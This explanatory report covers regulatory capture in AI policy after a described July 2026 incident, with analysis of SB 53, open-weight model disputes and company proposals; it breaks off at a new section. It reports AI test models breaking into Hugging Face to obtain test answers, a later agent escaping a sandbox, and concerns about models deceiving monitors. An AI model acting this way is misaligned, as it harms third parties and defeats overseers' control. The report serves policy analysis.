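# How leading AI developers shape regulation after an AI incident, and how rivals resist

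## The July 2026 incident and the rules in dispute

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, leads the AI market with Anthropic and Google. Governments look for rules after an event like this, and the people who know most about the technology tend to work for the firms that the rules would bind. The dispute is over whether leading firms use that position to protect themselves from competitors, and over how smaller firms and supporters of open models fight back.

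### What happened

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). (An agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes many steps without a person directing each one.) The company did not yet know whose model it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned down the models' usual refusals to test how well they could hack. The models then broke into Hugging Face's database to get the answers to the test, which no employee had told them to do.

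On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which attributed most of the activity to an internal research model. It dated the alert that led the company to the problem to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the incident public. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called it reckless that testing continued after the company had detected the behaviour, and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

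The harm was limited. The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Other services had smaller intrusions. By late July OpenAI had counted four affected accounts on four services, and Axios mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

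So the case for new rules rests more on what later models might do than on what these models did. Outsiders can only partly check this, because the companies still hold most of the relevant evidence. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, did investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report.

Other developers had incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* covered a similar case at Meta, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists further episodes up to October.

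### Regulatory capture and its two forms

Economists and lawyers use the term "regulatory capture" for the worry that a regulated industry will end up steering its regulator. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, defines capture as the process that turns regulation away from the public interest and towards particular groups. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it more widely as any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under the wider definition, a company that gets one clause changed by answering a government consultation has engaged in capture, even if the change was an improvement. From here on, this report uses "capture" in the narrower sense, which requires harm to the public.

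Firms can capture a regulator without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) recounts that George Stigler, whose work is the standard starting point on capture, treated it as a predictable outcome of regulation. The same paper lists the ordinary channels: firms know more than their regulators, people move between the two, and whoever sets the agenda shapes the result. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes regulated firms shaping rules in subtle, legal ways.

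Few people work in AI policy, so a legislator who wants expert advice on AI systems will often get it from someone who has worked for a developer or soon will. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a guide to putting California's AI safety law into practice, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to its notes on contributors, one author has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another author to the California office that receives companies' reports under the law. These moves are not evidence that the guide is slanted.

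Capture takes two forms. A firm may win new rules that it can bear but that hurt its competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how a large technology company can present its own internal practices as the responsible standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or differently built systems will struggle to comply. Alternatively, a firm may weaken the rules that bind it by lobbying to delay them, narrow them or remove their penalties. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the California law after lobbying by the tech industry. One statute can contain both forms if a company gets its own duties softened but keeps in place a requirement that mostly affects others.

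Calling a rule captured requires showing three things. First, the firm gains from the rule, even if only because the rule hurts its competitors more. Second, the firm influenced the rule, meaning that lawmakers would otherwise have written a different one or none. Third, the public is worse off than it would have been without the firm's influence.

A hygiene law might drive small dairies out of business and also stop outbreaks of disease. Large dairies would gain, and they may have lobbied hard for the law, but it is not captured if the illness prevented matters more to the public than the competition lost. A legislature might also pass a law for its own reasons that happens to suit a large firm, in which case the firm gains without having influenced the law.

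For AI, the public's loss is the hardest part to establish because it depends on how dangerous the models are, which people dispute. Someone who shares Amodei's fear about the next 6 to 12 months will accept a good deal of lost competition for a modest cut in risk, but those who blame these incidents on the companies' security lapses, as ABC News reports some critics of the industry do, probably won't.

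A company's support for regulation proves little by itself about its motives. The company may expect to gain on competitors, or it may fear the danger. It may also expect some law to pass anyway and prefer a mild one, or need to look responsible after an embarrassment. Any of these motives could explain OpenAI's reversal on California's law, which it lobbied against in 2025 and asked the state to extend in August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

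### Open and closed models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers can use it only through a service. (Many people call open-weight models "open-source", although a developer can publish the weights without releasing the training data and code.) The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide.

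The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, refuse some requests and switch it off. Publishing the weights gives up that control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, treats this loss of control as the starting point for any regulation. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can trace or destroy every copy. Perrigo also gives the common view that open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, open models would match the hacking ability of July's models between October 2026 and January 2027.

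But the incident also gave supporters of open models their best example. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Perrigo writes that the open model let Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but the company's disclosure describes using GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

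Free downloads compete with paid services, so a rule that restricts open weights also helps companies that sell closed models, whether or not its supporters intended that.

### The four kinds of rule

Licensing means that a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches such a scheme for "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, and calls it approval regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cites similar regimes for airlines, medicines, power plants and banks. Licensing is the most demanding of the four kinds because a developer cannot sell a model until it satisfies the authority. *Certified Safe* notes the standard objection that approval may concentrate development in large organisations, perhaps because they can out-lobby smaller competitors over how the process works.

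Mandatory pre-release testing requires a developer to let a government body or an outside evaluator check a model for dangerous abilities. Amodei asked for government tests of this kind in July. If the tester only reports its findings, the developer can still release the model, but if a bad result blocks release, the test is effectively a licence. It then matters a great deal who sets the pass mark and how much it costs to meet.

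Limits on open weights could be as blunt as a ban on publishing the weights of any model above some level of capability. One narrower option is export controls, which Khawam thinks can work, but only at the right chokepoints. Another is to bar particular foreign models. Perrigo notes a July report that the Trump administration was considering this for the leading Chinese models. A few days after that report, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against a ban on open weights. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) reasonably asks whether anyone could enforce a general ban.

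A compute threshold sets the amount of training computation above which other duties apply. Its attraction is that a developer can calculate a model's training computation in advance, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, each a single step of arithmetic. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running without a break would take about 116 days. Few organisations can pay for that much computation, so the threshold exempts most developers, but it also misses any models trained with less that turn out to be dangerous.

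### What California already requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The state law has national reach because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out. Ziosi and colleagues report that it has also already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

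Two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue, determine which developers SB 53 binds. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

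| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent) | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
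| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of models | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause in the last row applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties but cannot be fined under that clause. This fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although in the same findings it warns that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

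The safety framework is the core of the law. In it, a large developer explains how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and handles risks from using its own models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage because a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or other serious crime unsupervised, or evades control. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so a company could comply by setting itself easy rules and following them.

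Analysts disagree about whether the state can verify compliance with SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues say that companies design and disclose their own practices under this approach, and government bodies have the power to verify them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's wording seems to support the critics. It gives the state reports, a prohibition on misleading statements and the right to sue, but no general power to inspect a company or audit its models.

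SB 53 is modest compared with the four kinds of rule. It has a compute threshold, but it requires no licence or government test and does not distinguish between open and closed models. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 dropped this requirement, which critics had attacked as infeasible and as a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Even Newsom said that the new law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

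Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given how the law defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four branches require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. This branch is the closest fit to what OpenAI's models did, but lawyers could argue over each condition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's news outlet that Newsom should have chosen the original.

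### Three views of the companies' role

One view is that leading developers want to protect their market position, so they use an incident to press for rules that their competitors cannot afford to follow. Another is that they ask for binding rules because they believe the danger is real, and any damage to competitors is a side effect. A third is that company influence mostly weakens regulation, whatever the companies say in public.

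## The view that leading developers seek rules their rivals cannot afford

Companies usually fight regulation, but OpenAI and Anthropic ask for it. One explanation is that a rule can work as a moat, a lasting barrier against competitors. If a rule costs every developer the same amount, a large developer can easily afford it, and may recover the money by gaining customers from smaller firms that cannot.

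### Why firms ask for regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and profit from it. American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, though he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He argued that refiners didn't ask for the cash because new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry instead. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines to start since its creation in 1938.

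Firms also want the state to restrict substitutes for their products, as butter producers want it to restrict margarine. Stigler tested this on the American railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks by 1930. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the train, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across 48 states, Stigler found stricter weight limits where rail hauls were short, where few farmers had trucks and where roads were poor. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Protecting poor roads is also a good public reason to limit truck weights, so even in this example the railroads' interest explained only part of the limits.

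In the AI market, open-weight models are the margarine and closed models are the butter.

Stigler overstated his claim, as a retrospective in ProMarket points out. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, that a rule can do good on balance and still hurt competition. For example, American drug rules require expensive proof that a medicine is safe and works, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. Peltzman's version is more useful for AI because someone can accept it without thinking the danger is imaginary.

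Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how a firm can profit from a cost that both it and its competitors have to pay. The paper compares this tactic with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no competitor closes. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the firm raise its own prices. The firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does.

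Few legislators would vote for a law whose stated purpose was to enrich the largest firm in a market, so the firm needs a more acceptable public reason for it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, describes how campaigners with a moral aim can supply one. Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules as a government economist in the 1970s, and was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones. Some feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of these rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sell illegal alcohol, support them because they remove the legal competition. Regulators go along because the law is easy to administer. Yandle noticed that they generally prefer simple, uniform rules, which are also the most likely to put the same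 fixed cost on firms of every size.

Yandle later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. AI complicates the theory because the same person can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Someone at Anthropic may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also own shares that gain value if competitors struggle.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year in tests, auditors and lawyers. A leading developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.25% of it on compliance. A small developer with $100 million in revenue would spend 50%, which is 200 times the leading developer's share.

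Suppose every firm used to make 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. The small firm goes from earning $20 million a year to losing $30 million, so it closes unless its investors expect it to grow fast. The leader's profit falls from $4 billion to $3.95 billion, so it is worse off too unless it gains enough of the closed firms' customers.

Let R be the yearly revenue of the firms that close, s the share of it that the leader picks up, m the leader's profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and c its own compliance cost. The leader gains from the rule if

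s × m × R > c

Suppose 20 small firms close, freeing $2 billion of revenue, and the leader wins half of it. The leader keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar, up from its usual 20, because it can serve extra customers without training a new model. It therefore earns an extra $300 million and pays $50 million, for a net gain of $250 million. It would break even if the closed firms' combined revenue were about $333 million, so four closures of average-sized firms would be enough.

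If three leading developers split that business equally, each gets a sixth of the freed revenue. The 20 closures then bring each of them $100 million, or $50 million after compliance costs, which is much less than a single developer would gain by taking all of that business. It takes 11 closures for any of the three to come out ahead.

Salop and Scheffman's argument implies that the leader can also gain from higher prices, so fewer rivals, or none, need to close. If competitors pass the cost on to their customers, and the leader can then raise its own prices by more than 0.25% without losing sales, it recovers its $50 million.

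These results depend heavily on how much the rules cost each firm. At $1 million a year, the small firm would keep $19 million of its $20 million profit and stay open, so the leader would pay $1 million and gain nothing.

Now exempt every firm with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Profit without the rule | Profit if every firm pays | Profit if firms under $500 million are exempt |
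|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | Loss of $30 million | $20 million |
| $480 million | $96 million | $46 million | $96 million |
| $600 million | $120 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $3.95 billion | $3.95 billion |

The small firms stay open, so R is zero and the leader loses $50 million. A developer that wants to keep rivals out should therefore oppose the exemption. But the exemption also penalises growth. If a company's revenue grew from $480 million to $600 million, its profit would fall from $96 million to $70 million, and it would need revenue of $730 million to earn $96 million again. A leader might welcome this, since a company of that size is a more likely challenger than one with revenue of $100 million.

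Exemptions of this kind are common enough in politics that Stigler included them in his theory. He observed that small firms have more influence over political decisions than over the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%. California's SB 53 has a similar threshold, also at $500 million.

Some costs of regulation fall hardest on whichever developer is ahead. Waiting for a licence, for example, may shorten the period when its model has no equal. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom OpenAI hired in June 2026, made this point that month, writing that leading labs recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition cuts their margins (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a new model adds a tenth to the revenue of the $20 billion firm, each week of delay costs it about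 $38 million in sales and $12 million in profit. A five-week wait would therefore cost it more in profit than the $50 million compliance bill. Slow licensing gives a leading developer little protection from competitors unless they have to wait too.

### Sacks's case against the leading developers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's AI czar, co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In July 2026 he attacked the campaign against Chinese open-weight models. Critics said the models' makers had trained them on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. On the *All-In* podcast, Sacks said that treating the models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want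 Competition* (2026). He pointed out that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data.

A size exemption does not help start-ups like these, which might owe no compliance costs and still lose the model on which they built their product. The investment firm Foundation Capital, in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, notes that a few frontier labs sell the model itself, while for everyone else the model is a cost or a building block. A start-up that can no longer use a free model has to train its own or pay for access, so the leading developers can gain revenue from firms that never competed with them.

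By October, Sacks was saying that Anthropic had written a safety bill that was circulating in Congress and would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

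Sacks returned to this argument on 30 November, after Amodei had again asked Congress for binding rules, this time including independent audits. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the leading models take roughly 10^27 operations to train, about 100 times the proposed threshold. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second costs $3 an hour to rent (an assumed price), a training run at the threshold costs about $8 million. A company that can afford such a run may not be able to afford $50 million a year for compliance.

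Ball had raised a similar problem in 2025, before he joined OpenAI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology advances and eventually reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He preferred to regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models.

Sacks also argued on 30 November that big labs can absorb these fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). He added that the approach does not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

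If the illustrative rule cost $5 million per model instead of $50 million per firm, a leader with one family of four models would pay $20 million, or 0.1% of its revenue. A firm that earns $100 million from 40 custom models would pay $200 million, twice its revenue, but only if the rule covered custom models. A compute threshold would exclude most of them, because customising a model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. The small firm would be in trouble mainly if the law counted the original training, done by another company, towards the total for every customised copy. Sacks's warning is strongest against a bill that counts computation this way and has no exemption for small firms.

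Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise. Someone who shares that worry will think a rule that covers small developers is working as intended.

Sacks accepts some regulation. In a September interview with Bloomberg (summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026), he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, but he also thought transparency and audit standards were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wants product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline developers. The advantage of liability is that a firm whose products do no harm pays little. But liability also favours large firms,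 because one big lawsuit can bankrupt a start-up, while OpenAI can afford the lawyers.

In August Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*, replies that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Both points are true, but they only partly answer the accusation, because an industry can thrive even when no new companies enter it.

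Others besides Trump's advisers share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) concludes that some American measures may help those two companies compete for advantage while doing very little to govern what the technology can do.

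### The July quarrel over Chinese open models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models from early in the year. Ball posted about it on X the next day. He had advised the Trump White House on AI and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures (Stout, 2026; cloudmagazin, 2026; Lawfare).

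In the text that cloudmagazin quotes, Ball wrote, "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist." He meant that they slow progress at the frontier, because investors won't pay billions for a training run if a free model soon catches up with the result. He caused the most anger by guessing, as The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) recounts, that the administration would eventually realise it did not need to ban Chinese models, because agencies could create enough doubt about them that regulated companies would back away.

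Doubt of this kind can be very effective at keeping customers on closed models. Suppose a bank would save $2 million a year by switching to a Chinese open model, but its lawyers see a 5% chance that switching would later bring a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the bank stays with a closed model. That model's developer pays nothing, so c is zero in the condition above, and it gains from every customer who stays. A formal ban would be harder to arrange because, as Stout points out, blacklisting a Chinese company does not stop an American from downloading a public file, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials.

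Sacks called this "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable and said several federal agencies had already blocked Chinese AI with little justification. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of war, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" for AI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, said that Ball had urged the government to manufacture the uncertainty and then retracted the claim.

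Ball replied that he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation. This seems right, since The AI Daily Brief describes the remark as a guess, and Stout, who disagrees with Ball about nearly everything else, also treats it as a prediction. The prediction was also well informed. Axios reported around the same time that officials were working on measures against Chinese models, and one of its sources said that creating enough doubt to scare off regulated firms would achieve the aim without a ban. Ball was not simply repeating the case against Moonshot, either. Lawfare quotes him as saying that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance.

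So Ball's post is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted the warnings. Reports of what the companies were doing in Washington are more informative. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Shopifreaks' summary of another Axios report, American frontier labs had requested the ban on leading Chinese models that the administration was considering. If that is accurate, it matters far more than anything Ball posted. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework.

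The government also had its own reasons to act. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled chips in Thailand. According to the commentator Philippe Lemoine, cited in The AI Daily Brief, industry lobbyists, geopolitical hawks and people worried about AI safety all argued, for different reasons, that the administration should rein in Chinese open models. The hawks add a third group to Yandle's coalition, and they might have persuaded the administration without the lobbyists.

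The quarrel began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, wrote on 15 July that people in Washington had been expecting a White House move for weeks. Ball's 17 July post was a response to Kimi K3, written when the break-in was public but OpenAI's role in it was not. OpenAI's disclosure four days later gave the critics a new argument. Stout wrote that frontier labs should show they can contain their own models before they ask policymakers to restrict open ones.

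### What the view must still prove

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". His theory is about who profits from a rule. To show capture, critics also have to show that the companies influenced the rule and that the public lost.

The leaders might not even profit from such rules. Sacks's argument needs an estimate of what audits and tests would cost a small developer, since the worked example gives opposite answers at $50 million and $1 million. The profit also depends on where customers go when a small developer shuts down. If they download a free Chinese model, the leaders' share of the freed business, s, could be close to zero, and the leaders would have paid for a rule that helps Moonshot. Costly compliance rules would therefore protect the leaders much better if combined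 with restrictions on open weights. A company that lobbies for both deserves more suspicion than one that wants only audits.

The record up to early December contains little evidence that leading developers have influenced regulation. VandeHei and Allen count eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay with no new laws and no real enforcement. Chinese models are a more promising case for the critics, but the administration had its own trade and security reasons to act, so critics would need to show that it acted because the labs asked. To show that a rule harms the public, critics also have to say how much safety it would add. VandeHei and Allen's summary of Sacks's complaint, "rules giants can afford and startups can't", leaves that out.

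The companies' critics have interests too, so pointing to the companies' interests isn't enough. Sacks comes from venture capital, which profits from start-ups. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, finds the whole debate over open models extremely opportunistic.

In July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic had backed, according to Axios. Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and let the state impose penalties, and OpenAI's did not. A company that wanted rules its rivals could not afford should have preferred the more expensive version. OpenAI may have been protecting itself from costs instead, but if both support and opposition count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could count against the view. The view can be tested against the details a company argues for. A company that wants rules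 its rivals cannot afford should oppose exemptions for smaller developers and support low compute thresholds and charges on each model, while one that mainly fears the danger should accept rules that cost the largest developers the most.

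## The view that leading developers want binding rules because the danger is real

The companies may mean what they say. People at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may expect their next models to do far more harm than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and they may want a law because a company that is careful alone would fall behind its rivals. If so, they should be asking for rules that bind their own models, including unreleased ones.

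### What the companies asked for

Anthropic wanted binding rules before the July incident. It had supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 in 2025, but by June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was comparing political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard for their slowness. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports that he used the Federal Aviation Administration as a model and asked for outside audits of AI models above a compute threshold, with a government power to block any that failed. The incident probably got more people to listen to his case.

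On 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that the models were its own, Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models. American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had signed the industry letter against restrictions, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

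Amodei opposed a ban too. He argued that it would stop law-abiding American businesses from using the models but wouldn't stop criminals or the Chinese army, and he granted that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and whether it showed signs of misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. He praised proposals that exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, and thought that the tests would have to cover Chinese developers to be effective. He didn't define "sufficiently capable" or mention the Hugging Face incident.

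OpenAI's request in August was much closer to the incident. On 21 August its global affairs team asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Developers would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout. The request fits what went wrong in July, when OpenAI was testing unreleased models and the state decided that the break-in was not reportable. If the new duties had the same scope as the law's existing safety-framework duty, they would bind only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

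Amodei used the incident most directly in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to control the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he argued that every frontier company should act as if the July incident had happened to it.

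The steps in his September plan get harder as more parties have to agree. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check the company's promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of the other companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

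On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the details at length for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The law would have five parts:

- Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they start to train it or to use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
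- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
- Evaluators with an employee's access check that each company's safety practices work as it describes.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency can make the wait much longer.
- Models that reach certain levels of capability stay untrained or undeployed until safety and security have improved to match.

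These measures would all bind frontier companies, and the government could block their internal training as well as their releases. The waiting period comes from Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement. It would probably not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test of hacking ability, not while OpenAI was using the models to build better ones.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and its president, published their own proposal the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants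 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggest perplexity as the shared measure of progress. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better predictor scores lower. The score depends on which text the model has to predict, and two models with the same score might differ a lot in how well they can hack, so perplexity could at best trigger closer tests.

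In principle, Altman and Brockman would apply binding rules to every frontier developer, but Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman use a September accident to show what a company loses when it is cautious alone. An AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models.

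Google has asked for less. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. It is unclear what such a pact would require anyone to do.

### Why a company would ask for a law

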